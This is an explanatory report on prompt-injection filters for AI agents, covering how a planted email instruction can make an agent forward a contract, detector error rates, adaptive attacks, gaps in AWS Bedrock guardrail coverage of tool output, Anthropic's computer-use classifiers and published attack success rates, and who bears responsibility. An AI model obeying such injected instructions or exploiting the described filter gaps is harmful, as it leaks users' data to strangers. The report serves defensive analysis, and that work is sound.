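# Operator-run filters against prompt injection: how well they work and who is responsible when they fail

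## Prompt injection, the filters against it and the parties involved

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. An attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows the instructions in that text although the user never gave them. The attack does the most damage against agents, language models that use tools such as email, a browser or a database to act in several steps. Besides giving a bad answer, as a chatbot would, an agent can follow a planted instruction to send out a file.

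Companies that deploy agents commonly filter material before the agents read it, but the filters miss some attacks. When an attack gets through, the model's developer, the company hosting the model, the agent's developer and the user can each point to something another party might have done to prevent it.

### How planted text redirects an agent

Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The request joins the model's context, the running text from which the model makes its predictions. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that built the assistant, comes before the request. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details it needs. Here the call is a command to fetch unread mail. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the call and adds the result, known as tool output,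 to the context. From this longer text the model writes either another tool call or the finished summary. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the same loop into six steps, of which two, a database lookup and a written-out plan, are optional.

One of the morning's messages is from a stranger and contains, among ordinary sentences, a request that the assistant forward the latest contract to an outside address. If the attack works, the model outputs a tool call to find the contract, then another to send it. The harness executes both calls, which have the same form as calls the user wanted.

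Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to the shared context, which puts the trusted system prompt and user request in the same sequence as the stranger's untrusted message. Developers put separators between the parts, but the model processes a separator as more text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection at its root with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no such division between commands and input to enforce, because "there is only ever 'next token'".

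He therefore doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with privileges that a less privileged party can get it to misuse. Here, the stranger cannot open the user's files but may get the assistant to do so. His argument concerns only the model, and ordinary software around it can still block the contract from being sent.

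The term prompt injection dates from 2022, and early work on it assumed an attacker who typed into the model directly. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, in which the instructions arrive in content that the model retrieves. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where instructions on a web page affected the model even when the text was invisible to visitors. They also identified assistants that read email, look up personal data and send mail as a likely future target. Such assistants are now common, and the indirect form is the one that matters for a company deploying them, because the attacker needs no account or access, only an address to write to.

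### Where a safeguard can act

A filter can screen the stranger's message before the model reads it. Input filtering uses fixed rules, such as a list of suspicious phrases, or a detector, which is a classifier that scores text for signs of an injection. David C is wary of phrase lists because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly. Developers can also mark outside text as data before the model receives it, which makes the model less likely to act on it.

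The main defence inside the model is training. Some developers train their models to rank the system prompt and the user's request above anything from a third party. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for developers of advanced models, also lists classifiers that work on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. A company that only rents the model over a network can rarely add either defence.

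When the model proposes to forward the contract, the harness can check the tool call before executing it. It can compare the call with the user's request (a summary requires no outgoing mail), apply a fixed limit on recipients, or ask the user to approve. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that users sometimes tune out repeated approval requests.

The last opportunity to stop an attack comes when data leaves the system. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack as combining a source, which is a way to influence the agent, with a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the example, the source is the inbox and the sink is outgoing mail. OpenAI built a check for ChatGPT that looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to a third party. The check then either shows the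 user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Checking outgoing data can also stop leaks that look nothing like a forwarded file, such as a web address containing private data.

Output monitoring includes checks on the proposed action and on the exit, and it can also run afterwards, over logs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. Several such controls together can still fail. Anthropic trains its models against injections, monitors live traffic and hires outside testers, but says the combination is no guarantee. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after all the safeguards in use. David C advises organisations that cannot tolerate this risk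 to consider whether a language model suits the job.

### How a detector works and how to score it

A detector takes a piece of text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software around the agent drops the text, or stops the task and asks a person. Liu (2026) describes this arrangement in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, with a default threshold of 0.5, and says it is popular because a company can add a detector without changing the agent or the model. The detectors in that study accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a long message has to go through in segments.

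An ordinary detector receives only the message. This makes the attack in the email case harder to detect, because requests to forward a contract are normal in office mail, and only the sender, the recipient and the user's purpose make this one an attack. OpenAI goes further and compares detecting a well-developed injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One remedy is to show a general-purpose model both the user's request and the tool output. Liu asks the model whether the output is trying to get the assistant to go beyond the user's request, and uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score.

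Two rates describe a detector's performance. In this invented example, the assistant receives 10,020 messages in one month, 20 of which contain an injection, and the detector sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected messages | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless messages | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of injected texts that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Of the 116 flagged messages, 100 are harmless, because harmless messages are so much more common than injected ones. If a summary draws on 20 harmless messages, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one of them halts the task is 1 − 0.99²⁰, about 18%.

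With a higher threshold, a detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. At 0.9, the same detector might flag only 10 harmless messages but also only 10 injected ones, for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 50%. A fair comparison of two detectors therefore requires the same false-alarm rate, and Liu reports detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Real detectors differ widely on both measures.

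Neither rate measures how often a file gets out. The attack success rate does, because it is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Suppose four of 20 injected messages pass the filter, the model's training leads it to resist three of them, and the agent obeys the fourth and forwards a contract. The attack success rate is then 1 in 20, or 5%, although the detector missed 20%. A low attack success rate can also make a filter look better than it is, because the model may resist most attacks while the detector contributes almost nothing.

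### Attackers who revise

All of these figures depend on whether the attacks are static or adaptive. A static attack is a text written in advance, without reference to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises against the defence until it works. In the email case, a static attacker copies a known trick from a public collection and sends it. An adaptive attacker sets up a similar assistant behind a similar filter, tries different wordings until one gets through, and only then sends the stranger's message.

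Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers have learned little about the strength of most defences because they have tested them against fixed collections of old attacks. Their own method is to produce candidate texts, score each by its effect on the defended system, and use the scores to produce better ones, repeatedly. Either a program or a person can do this. They assume that the attacker knows the design of the defence and has ample computing power, which is the usual assumption in computer security.

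Most criminals who write to an office inbox may not resemble that attacker. Nasr and colleagues test whether a defence holds at all, and accept that they don't measure how much effort it takes to break. For an operator, that effort matters too. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, and failed tool calls in the logs could reveal them. But many detectors, including most of those that Liu tested, can be downloaded, so an attacker can rehearse against a private copy and leave no trace in anyone's logs. Detection rates from static tests are best read as upper limits, which is how Liu presents them.

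### Who can see and change what

Four parties are involved in the email assistant. The model developer trains the model, which largely determines how readily the model acts on instructions in a message. The developer does not know in advance which mailboxes and tools its customers will connect. The platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, is the service that others use to build and run agents on a model. Because requests and outputs pass through its machines, the platform can offer a filter, but it has little way of knowing whether an outside address belongs to the customer's lawyer or to a thief.

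The operator is the organisation that builds or deploys the agent and decides what it may read and do. Contracts often call this party the "customer" and EU law calls it the "deployer", while Anthropic uses "operator" in the constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave. The operator writes the system prompt, selects the tools, sets permissions and can log each step of a run. It can also install a detector or an approval step, but it usually cannot alter the model. The user starts the task and grants access to a mailbox. The user sees the summary and perhaps a request for approval, but quite possibly never sees the stranger's message itself.

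These are roles, and one company may hold several. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the model developer, the system deployer and the user. In its example, another company builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's service. OpenAI is the model developer because it trained the model, and it also runs the infrastructure that serves the model and connects it to tools. The other company chooses the system prompt and builds the interface. The two companies share the role of system deployer, which covers both the "platform" and the "operator". If OpenAI had sold the finished assistant itself, it would have held every role except the user's.

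The white paper also describes an assistant that is told to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead books a flight to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have not let the assistant make purchases, and the airline could have required human consent. Shavit and colleagues observe that each party can arguably blame another, and that in the worst case the one held responsible could not reasonably have prevented the outcome. The same argument could be made about the forwarded contract.

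### Three senses of "responsible"

Part of that argument is about what "responsible" means. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish causing an event, having the tasks and duties of a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. For a filter, it is useful to distinguish who runs it, who is accountable for it and who pays for the losses when it fails.

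A contract may give the operator the task of running the safeguard, which includes installing the detector, choosing the threshold and dealing with the alarms. Porter and colleagues hold that such a task should be clear and practically achievable for whoever has it. "Keep the agent secure" is too vague to meet that standard. An employee asked to check two hundred proposed actions a day has a task that can't practically be done, and may become a "liability sink", the nearest person on whom the consequences of everyone else's decisions fall.

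In this report, accountability is an institutional relationship in which a party must explain to a regulator or a customer what happened, and faces consequences if the explanation is inadequate. Porter and colleagues use the word for moral blame. The operator may be accountable to the client whose contract leaked even if the platform ran the filter. A good explanation requires records, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that fragmented logs and long chains of automated decisions can make the cause of an agent's action hard to trace.

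Legal liability means exposure to a court order to pay compensation or to a penalty. In negligence, the most common route in English-speaking legal systems, the client would have to show that the operator owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss of a kind the duty covers. A missed attack does not prove a breach, because the test is what a reasonable organisation would have done, and even good detectors miss some attacks. A contract between the platform and the operator about who runs the filter generally creates no duties towards the client, who never signed it. Strict liability for defective products follows different rules and can apply to a supplier that never agreed to run a filter.

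## Amazon Bedrock makes prevention the customer's job

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs Bedrock, which offers models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and other developers. AWS is the platform, and a customer that deploys an agent is the operator. AWS states in *Prompt injection security*, a page of the Bedrock documentation, that the responsibility for preventing vulnerabilities like prompt injection "lies with the customer".

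This follows from the shared responsibility model, AWS's general rule for dividing security work. AWS secures the data centres, the network and the Bedrock service, and the customer secures the application it builds on them. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the same division to the company's newer agent platform and adds that the customer's responsibility depends partly on which AWS service it uses. The division is harder to apply to a language model than to a rented server, where AWS protects the building and the customer controls who can log in. A language model can mistake an outsider's text for a command, and the customer rents the model and usually cannot alter it.

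### The measures AWS expects

AWS asks customers to check all user input before sending it to a model, for example by removing special characters and verifying that the text has the expected format. It also asks them to give each application only the access it needs (least privilege), test regularly for prompt injection, and keep AWS's software libraries up to date. Most of this advice would suit any web application. A format check works well on a field that should hold a date or an account number, but it does little for an email assistant because almost any sentence can appear in a legitimate email.

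For agents, AWS adds measures that deal with language. The customer can attach a guardrail, AWS's name for a configurable set of filters, and write a system prompt that states what the agent may and may not do. The customer can also use a pre-processing prompt, with which a model judges whether the user's input is safe before the agent starts work. AWS describes this last step in one place as something customers can enable, but AWS's *Configure advanced prompts* lists it as enabled by default. The setting hardly matters for the attack in the email example, because the step classifies the user's request, and a request to summarise the morning's messages is harmless.

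In its general guidance on agents, AWS recommends testing the agent with a standard set of attacks and ordinary requests after every release or settings change, and keeping baseline figures for detection and false alarms. It calls the prompt-attack filter in a guardrail "an essential requirement", but warns customers not to rely on prompts and guardrails alone.

### How a guardrail screens for attacks

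A guardrail checks text against several categories, including hate, violence and "prompt attack". For prompt attacks, the customer sets the filter's strength to none, low, medium or high, and decides whether the guardrail blocks what it flags or only reports it. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines these attacks as user prompts that try to override the developer's instructions, extract them, or get past the model's safety training. This definition fits direct attacks, which the user types, better than indirect ones, such as instructions in a stranger's email to the user. But AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a blog post about indirect attacks, tells customers to label retrieved documents and other outside text as user input so that the filter checks them too.

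The labels are necessary because legitimate instructions resemble attacks. A bank's system prompt might tell the model that it is a banking assistant, and an attacker's text might tell it that it is a chemistry expert. To help the filter distinguish them, the customer labels the untrusted text with tags, and the filter examines only the tagged text. Some customers call a model directly through Bedrock's InvokeModel operation. If they omit the tags, the guardrail's other filters screen the complete prompt, as AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains, but the prompt-attack filter screens nothing. AWS also recommends using a new tag for each request so that attackers cannot predict it. In effect, the customer's own code has to separate instructions from data because the model does not.

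A newer function leaves even more to the customer. AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* introduces a check that returns a score from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2, but doesn't block anything itself. The customer's software must act on the score. AWS suggests that a financial application might block at 0.4 and a creative-writing tool only at 0.8.

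### What an attached guardrail leaves unread

AWS lists four points where a Bedrock agent needs protection against indirect injection: the user's input, the input to a tool, the tool's output and the final answer. A guardrail attached to the agent covers only the user's input and the final answer. Of those two, it checks only the user's input for prompt attacks, according to documentation from the data company Redpanda.

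| Text | Does an attached guardrail screen it? | What the customer can add |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Yes, including for prompt attacks if configured | A pre-processing prompt |
| Tool call | No | A guardrail check in the tool's code, or user approval |
| Tool output | No | A guardrail check in the tool's code |
| Final answer | Yes, but not for prompt attacks | Masking of personal data |

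In the email example, the assistant fetches the stranger's message as tool output, so the guardrail never checks it. The guardrail also doesn't check the tool calls that find and forward the contract. It checks only the user's request, which is innocent, and the finished summary, which appears after the assistant has forwarded the contract.

Customers can close the gap with their own code. AWS's ApplyGuardrail function runs a guardrail on whatever text the customer submits. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* gives sample code for the Strands toolkit. The code calls ApplyGuardrail before the agent starts, before each tool call and after each tool returns.

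Copying the sample may not protect against injection in tool results. The sample submits those results to the guardrail as output, and if Redpanda is right that prompt-attack detection runs only on input, the guardrail will apply its other filters to a web page or an email but won't check for prompt attacks. AWS's sample for the newer scoring function checks the user's message for injection, but checks tool output only for violence, hate, email addresses and US social security numbers. Both samples are illustrations that a careful engineer would adapt, but a hurried one could easily end up with a filter on tool output that never checks for injected instructions.

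AWS knows that customers leave this gap. In *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, it grades customers on a five-level scale. A company at level two has a guardrail with prompt-attack detection but covers tool output inconsistently, and it doesn't assign a control to every source of input until level three. AWS lists as a common problem that customers check user messages rigorously but do little to cover tool output and retrieved content, which it counts among "the most commonly targeted vectors". A guardrail attached to a Bedrock agent in the ordinary way has the same weakness.

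AWS closed this agent service to new customers on July 30, 2026, and renamed it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Existing customers can keep using it, with no planned end date. The replacement, AgentCore, has no direct equivalent of the pre-processing prompt. Its guardrail checks run in a gateway between the agent and its tools, which is a better place to catch a planted instruction. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) states that customers write the policies and pay by use.

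Customers of the older service also pay for filtering. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the customer pays for every evaluation, and if the guardrail blocks the model's answer, the customer still pays for that answer. The charges are small. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced a cut in the price of content filters to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, the unit AWS uses to bill for text. If each of the 10,020 monthly messages in the earlier example came to five units, screening them once would cost about $7.50. At the roughly €0.26 that AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists for its European Sovereign Cloud, it would cost about €13. The operator will spend far more on the engineers who connect the filter to each tool and on the staff who deal with a hundred false alarms a month.

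### Why leave filtering to the operator

The best reason for leaving prevention to the operator is that the operator knows what its data normally looks like. A law firm's assistant may forward contracts to outside addresses all day, while the same action by a hospital's appointment assistant would be alarming. David C recommends that system designers understand what normal behaviour looks like and log enough to notice departures from it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agent products, that a platform on which businesses build their own agents cannot anticipate every setting in which those agents will work.

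The operator also sets permissions, which determine how much a successful attack can achieve. David C endorses the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then open the user's contracts. AWS can supply the controls, but only the operator can judge which tasks would still be worth doing under the rule.

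Customers' tolerance for false alarms varies just as much. If a security company's agent reads reports about prompt injection, a strict filter would constantly flag them. AWS warns that overly broad rules erode users' trust and lead teams to weaken or disable the rules. A single threshold for every Bedrock customer could therefore leave some with less protection than a looser threshold they chose themselves.

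AWS also has commercial reasons to leave prevention to customers. It sells filtering as a metered option, and a compulsory filter would add cost and delay for customers whose agents read only trusted internal records. AWS also tells customers that built-in protections differ between models and that their security chiefs should help choose one. If it promised to prevent prompt injection, it would be vouching for the behaviour of every model it hosts, including those trained by other companies.

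AWS probably does this for legal reasons. If it promised to prevent prompt injection, customers could bring a claim after every missed attack, and one weakness in a shared filter could cause losses at thousands of them in the same week. Because its documentation assigns prevention to the customer, AWS can argue that it never took on that responsibility. That argument is stronger against the customer, who could have read the documentation, than against the client whose contract leaked.

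These reasons make a good case for letting customers choose thresholds and permissions, but a weaker one for leaving tool output unscreened until customers write code to screen it. AWS already builds the detector and automatically updates the underlying models, while advising customers to keep testing their guardrails. It could apply the filter to every input by default and let customers loosen it or turn it off, which would leave them with the same choices.

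### The comparison with SQL injection

AWS defends this division of responsibility by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. Its database services provide a secure database engine, and customers are responsible for preventing SQL injection in the code they write around it. AWS argues that Bedrock likewise provides a secure foundation for processing language, and that customers are responsible for preventing prompt injection.

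The standard remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname. If the programmer builds the database command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. With a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately, so the database treats the surname only as a value to look up.

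David C calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, because he finds that security professionals with web application experience assume the two work in a similar way. A model has no equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps instructions separate from data in SQL. He therefore regards training, marking outside text and running detectors as attempts to impose a separation that the technology lacks. He tells organisations to beware of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

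AWS agrees with him on the technical point. In its blog post on indirect injection, AWS contrasts the attack with SQL injection and acknowledges that indirect injection has no single remedy. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* goes further, saying that models do not reliably tell commands from data and that anyone who wants layered security must treat the model as "an untrusted actor". They still disagree about what customers can reasonably be required to do.

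A customer can fully meet a duty to prevent SQL injection with little effort, so a successful attack is good evidence that someone skipped a well-known step. But a customer can follow every item on AWS's list for prompt injection and still lose the contract. Nobody can fulfill a duty to prevent prompt injection, read literally, so it fails Porter and colleagues' requirement that tasks be practically achievable. For the same reason, a successful prompt injection is poor evidence of carelessness.

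A workable duty would cover both how likely an injection is to succeed and how much damage it can do. David C puts most weight on damage. He wants designers to rely on fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and to assume that an injection could be as harmful as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. An outside auditor can check whether a company has done this. For example, it takes an afternoon to find out whether an assistant that reads strangers' email can send attachments to any address.

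The analogy is also weak on the supplier's side. Parameterised queries work because the database engine keeps the command and the value apart, and the customer only has to use that feature. In Bedrock, the model takes the place of the engine, and it has no such feature. AWS does advise customers to use parameterised queries and to avoid string concatenation (pasting pieces of text together), but these measures protect a database behind the agent. They don't protect the agent itself, which cannot read an email without adding the text to its context.

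The analogy partly holds, because in both cases the application's developer decides which outside text to accept and how much access the software has, and least privilege limits the damage from either attack. But David C's history of SQL injection suggests that assigning responsibility may not be enough. The attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few had dealt with the risk. They became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better approaches and defaults. Tool suppliers set most defaults, so application developers probably did not solve the problem alone.

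### The same division at other suppliers

OpenAI gives similar work to companies that build agents on its models. *Safety in building agents*, its guide for users of the agent-assembly tool Agent Builder, recommends keeping untrusted text out of developer messages, because the model gives these precedence over what users write. It also recommends keeping approvals on for every tool operation, including reads. Agent Builder's guardrails screen user inputs for jailbreak attempts and personal information, and OpenAI describes them as an effective first wave of protection but "not foolproof". OpenAI also trains the models, and it directs builders to GPT-5 models, which it describes as more robust against indirect injection. AWS cannot offer the same for Claude or Llama, which it rents out but does not train.

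Its most distinctive advice is to pass only structured data between steps. One step of the email assistant could read each message and output only the sender, the date and a topic from a fixed list. The step with access to files and outgoing mail would receive those fields but not the message text. This would suit an assistant that sorts mail, but it is less useful for one that summarises mail, because a summary is free text and can include an injected instruction. Asking users to approve every read also has a practical drawback, since Anthropic found that users sometimes tune out repeated requests.

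The survey by Staufer and colleagues suggests that this division is common among products for businesses. They examined 30 agents available at the end of 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise. Consumer products tended to come with built-in safeguards, while platforms for building agents, such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offered optional guardrail modules and published little about built-in protection. Seven of the 13 enterprise products had documented ways for customers to set up guardrails but no documented sandboxing or other containment. Across all 30 agents, the survey counts seven as providing defences against prompt injection and nine as having no documented guardrails.

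Staufer and colleagues read public documents and invited corrections from the companies, but did not test the products, so some of the nine may have protections they do not advertise. A documented defence may also be weak. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but security researchers still found several such vulnerabilities in its Comet browser during 2025.

The pattern arises because builder platforms have business customers to whom they can pass the work of prevention. A company that sells a finished consumer agent chooses the tools and writes the system prompt itself, so it has no such customer. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on HubSpot's platform as a joint product of the platform and the business that configures it, in which neither can fully see or control what the other contributed. For instance, the business cannot inspect how the underlying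 model behaves. HubSpot puts a protective layer around the model and requires approval for actions by default, but the customer is responsible for safeguards specific to its agent.

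## Anthropic runs its own filter on its computer-use tool

Amazon leaves customers to screen what their agents' tools return, but Anthropic does some of that screening itself for one tool, which lets Claude operate a computer. The operator's software sends Claude a screenshot, and Claude replies with an action, such as clicking or typing text. The software performs the action in an environment the operator controls, then sends a new screenshot. The current version of the tool has 17 such actions, according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*.

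A computer-use agent reads whatever appears on the screen. If the email assistant worked this way, it would open the inbox in a browser and read the stranger's request from a screenshot. The screenshot would also include any advertisements or pop-ups, where an attacker could plant instructions too.

### From precautions to classifiers

Anthropic released the tool as a public beta in October 2024. In its announcement, *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic named prompt injection as a concern and told beta users to take precautions. It already had classifiers, but they were meant to catch people who misused the tool on purpose.

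In the tool's first documentation, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude would sometimes follow commands in a web page or an image against the user's instructions. It recommended that operators run the agent in a separate virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, keep login details and other sensitive data away from it, restrict it to an approved list of websites, and have a person confirm consequential steps such as payments. It also asked them to warn end users of the risks and obtain their consent. Anthropic left all these measures to operators, and most of them limited the damage from an injection without making one less likely to succeed.

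In a 2025 version, Anthropic kept the precautions and added two defences of its own. It had trained the model to resist injections, and it now automatically ran classifiers on requests that used the tool. When a classifier flagged a screenshot, it steered the model to ask the user for confirmation before the next action.

Anthropic's May 2026 developer guide, *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, describes the classifiers as probes that scan content entering Claude's context. They look for text hidden in a page, instructions embedded in images, and deceptive buttons or windows. Probes usually read a model's activations, which would fit Anthropic's statement that the checks run alongside the model and add almost no delay. An operator that rents Claude cannot add such a probe, and would have to extract the words from each screenshot before using an ordinary text detector.

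### What happens after a flag

In the current version, a flag steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it. The screenshot stays in the context and the task continues. With a conventional detector, such as those Liu tested, the surrounding software would drop the text or stop the task.

Neither of those responses suits a computer-use agent very well. Without the screenshot, the agent cannot tell what is on the screen. Stopping at every flag would interrupt too many tasks, because a task can involve dozens of screenshots. At the 1% false-alarm rate of the earlier example, false alarms would halt about 40% of tasks with 50 harmless screenshots. When a flag only makes the model check, a false alarm adds a little extra reasoning or one question to the user.

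The drawback is that the model the attacker is trying to deceive still makes the decision. Flagged text, unlike deleted text, remains in the context and may still lead the model to conclude that the user wanted the action. An injection is most likely to succeed when it closely resembles the task. For example, a request to send the contract to "our new lawyer" would be more plausible to an assistant handling legal mail than to one booking flights.

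Anthropic is stricter in Claude in Chrome, its own browser extension. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes one classifier that checks incoming content and another that checks each action before it runs. When either flags a risk, the extension blocks the action or pauses for the user's approval. Anthropic can do this because it supplies both the model and the software around it. With the computer-use tool, the operator supplies that software. Anthropic could refuse to answer a flagged request, but that would end the task.

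Steering works poorly when no human is present, because under the 2025 arrangement the model would ask a question that nobody could answer. In Anthropic's sample code, the run ends when the model replies without a tool call, so a program built on that code could treat the unanswered question as the finished result.

The current check relies less on the user being present, because the model can compare the instruction with the original request. That should be enough when an agent told to pay invoices encounters an instruction to forward contracts. It is harder when a legitimate website gives instructions of its own. A supplier's payment portal might require visitors to download a new form and upload their bank details again. The user never asked for this but may well want it done, and a fraudster's page could show the same words. An unattended agent has to guess whether the instruction is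 genuine, whereas a person could find out with a phone call.

Anthropic says the protection may not be ideal for unattended use, for example, and operators can ask its support staff to turn the classifiers off. But a hijacked agent can go unnoticed longest when it runs unattended, so an operator that opts out for this reason needs tighter limits on what the agent can reach.

### What the offer covers

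The classifiers run by default with the official tool, at no charge. The only choice Anthropic describes for operators is whether to have them on or off, while Amazon's customers can set the strength of their filter.

Many developers define their own functions for taking screenshots and clicking instead of using the official tool, and as of May 2026 the classifiers did not run on those functions. Anthropic invited these developers to fill in an interest form and said it would follow up as the capability became available, so filling in the form did not guarantee protection. A company could therefore lose the filter through an engineering decision that its security staff never reviewed, such as replacing the official click function with one that better suited its software.

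Coverage also depends on how the agent reads its material. Anthropic commits to scanning what the computer-use tool returns, which includes the stranger's message if the email assistant opens the inbox on a screen. The commitment does not appear to apply if the assistant fetches the same message as text through an email tool that the operator wrote.

### What the operator still has to do

Anthropic describes the classifiers as one layer of defence and "not a complete solution". It asks every operator to have a person confirm irreversible actions, such as purchases and outgoing messages, and calls this "the single most effective mitigation" however well the classifiers perform. It also asks operators to remove tools that a task does not need, log every action with its screenshot, and state in the system prompt that text on web pages and in emails does not come from the user. As in the first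 version, it asks operators to inform end users and obtain their consent.

Anthropic warns that logging the agent in to applications raises the risk of a bad outcome, but operators can't easily avoid this because most office work requires a login. An operator can limit the added risk by giving the agent its own account with few permissions, but eliminating it would mean restricting the agent to public websites.

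Approval steps have also become more complicated, because Claude can now return several actions in one reply, such as clicking the recipient field, typing an address and clicking "Send". Anthropic tells operators to run the approval check before each action, since one reply can complete a multistep operation. An operator that checks only the first action might approve a harmless click and let the email go out unchecked.

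The operator also chooses the model, and models differ widely in how well they resist injections. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, reports how often a single attempt succeeded against computer-use agents with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting. The rate was 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 12.0% for the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and 0.43% for Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale.

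### Published attack success rates

Anthropic publishes these rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany its models. For browser agents, it has used an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in 2025, it gave this attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and measured the share of attacks that succeeded.

The February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 shows that attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. As the technology news site VentureBeat reported, a single attempt on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards lowered that rate by only about a quarter. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all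 200 attempts without added safeguards.

The safeguards made far more difference in the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, which reports browser-use tests in 129 environments. With thinking on, they cut the success rate of attack attempts from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. With thinking off, no attack succeeded with the safeguards on.

These results don't show how much the safeguards improved between February and May, because the 57.1% is the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds, while the 0.5% is an average over single attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, at least one of 200 would succeed about 63% of the time. But real attempts are not independent. On Opus 4.6, a 17.8% chance per attempt would have compounded to almost 100% after 200 independent attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6%, presumably because nothing the attacker tried worked in some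 environments. A persistent attacker's chance of success against Opus 4.8 with safeguards is therefore probably well below 63%, though above 0.5%.

Anthropic's tests also change from card to card. Mythos Preview had an attack success rate of 0.68% for browser use without safeguards in the April results and 5.9% in the May card. The attacks or environments had probably become harder, so comparisons are safest within a single card.

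Later models did better still. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who were allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real conditions, it would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, so an operator running thousands of tasks on untrusted websites should not assume the rate is zero.

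Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but that it is in some cases more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Anthropic ran the card's agent tests in coding and computer-use settings without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so they measure the model's own resistance, not the filter's contribution. Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but none of the rates above describes that model.

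Anthropic sells the models and also designs most of these tests. Its automated attacker draws on known techniques, so it is a less demanding test than the adaptive search that Nasr and colleagues use. For Claude in Chrome with Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% against a combination of known techniques, but warns that its evaluations may not cover novel attacks. It still discloses more than OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI's card for that model, as VentureBeat describes it, covers prompt injection in a single section on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services.

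### For and against a supplier-run filter

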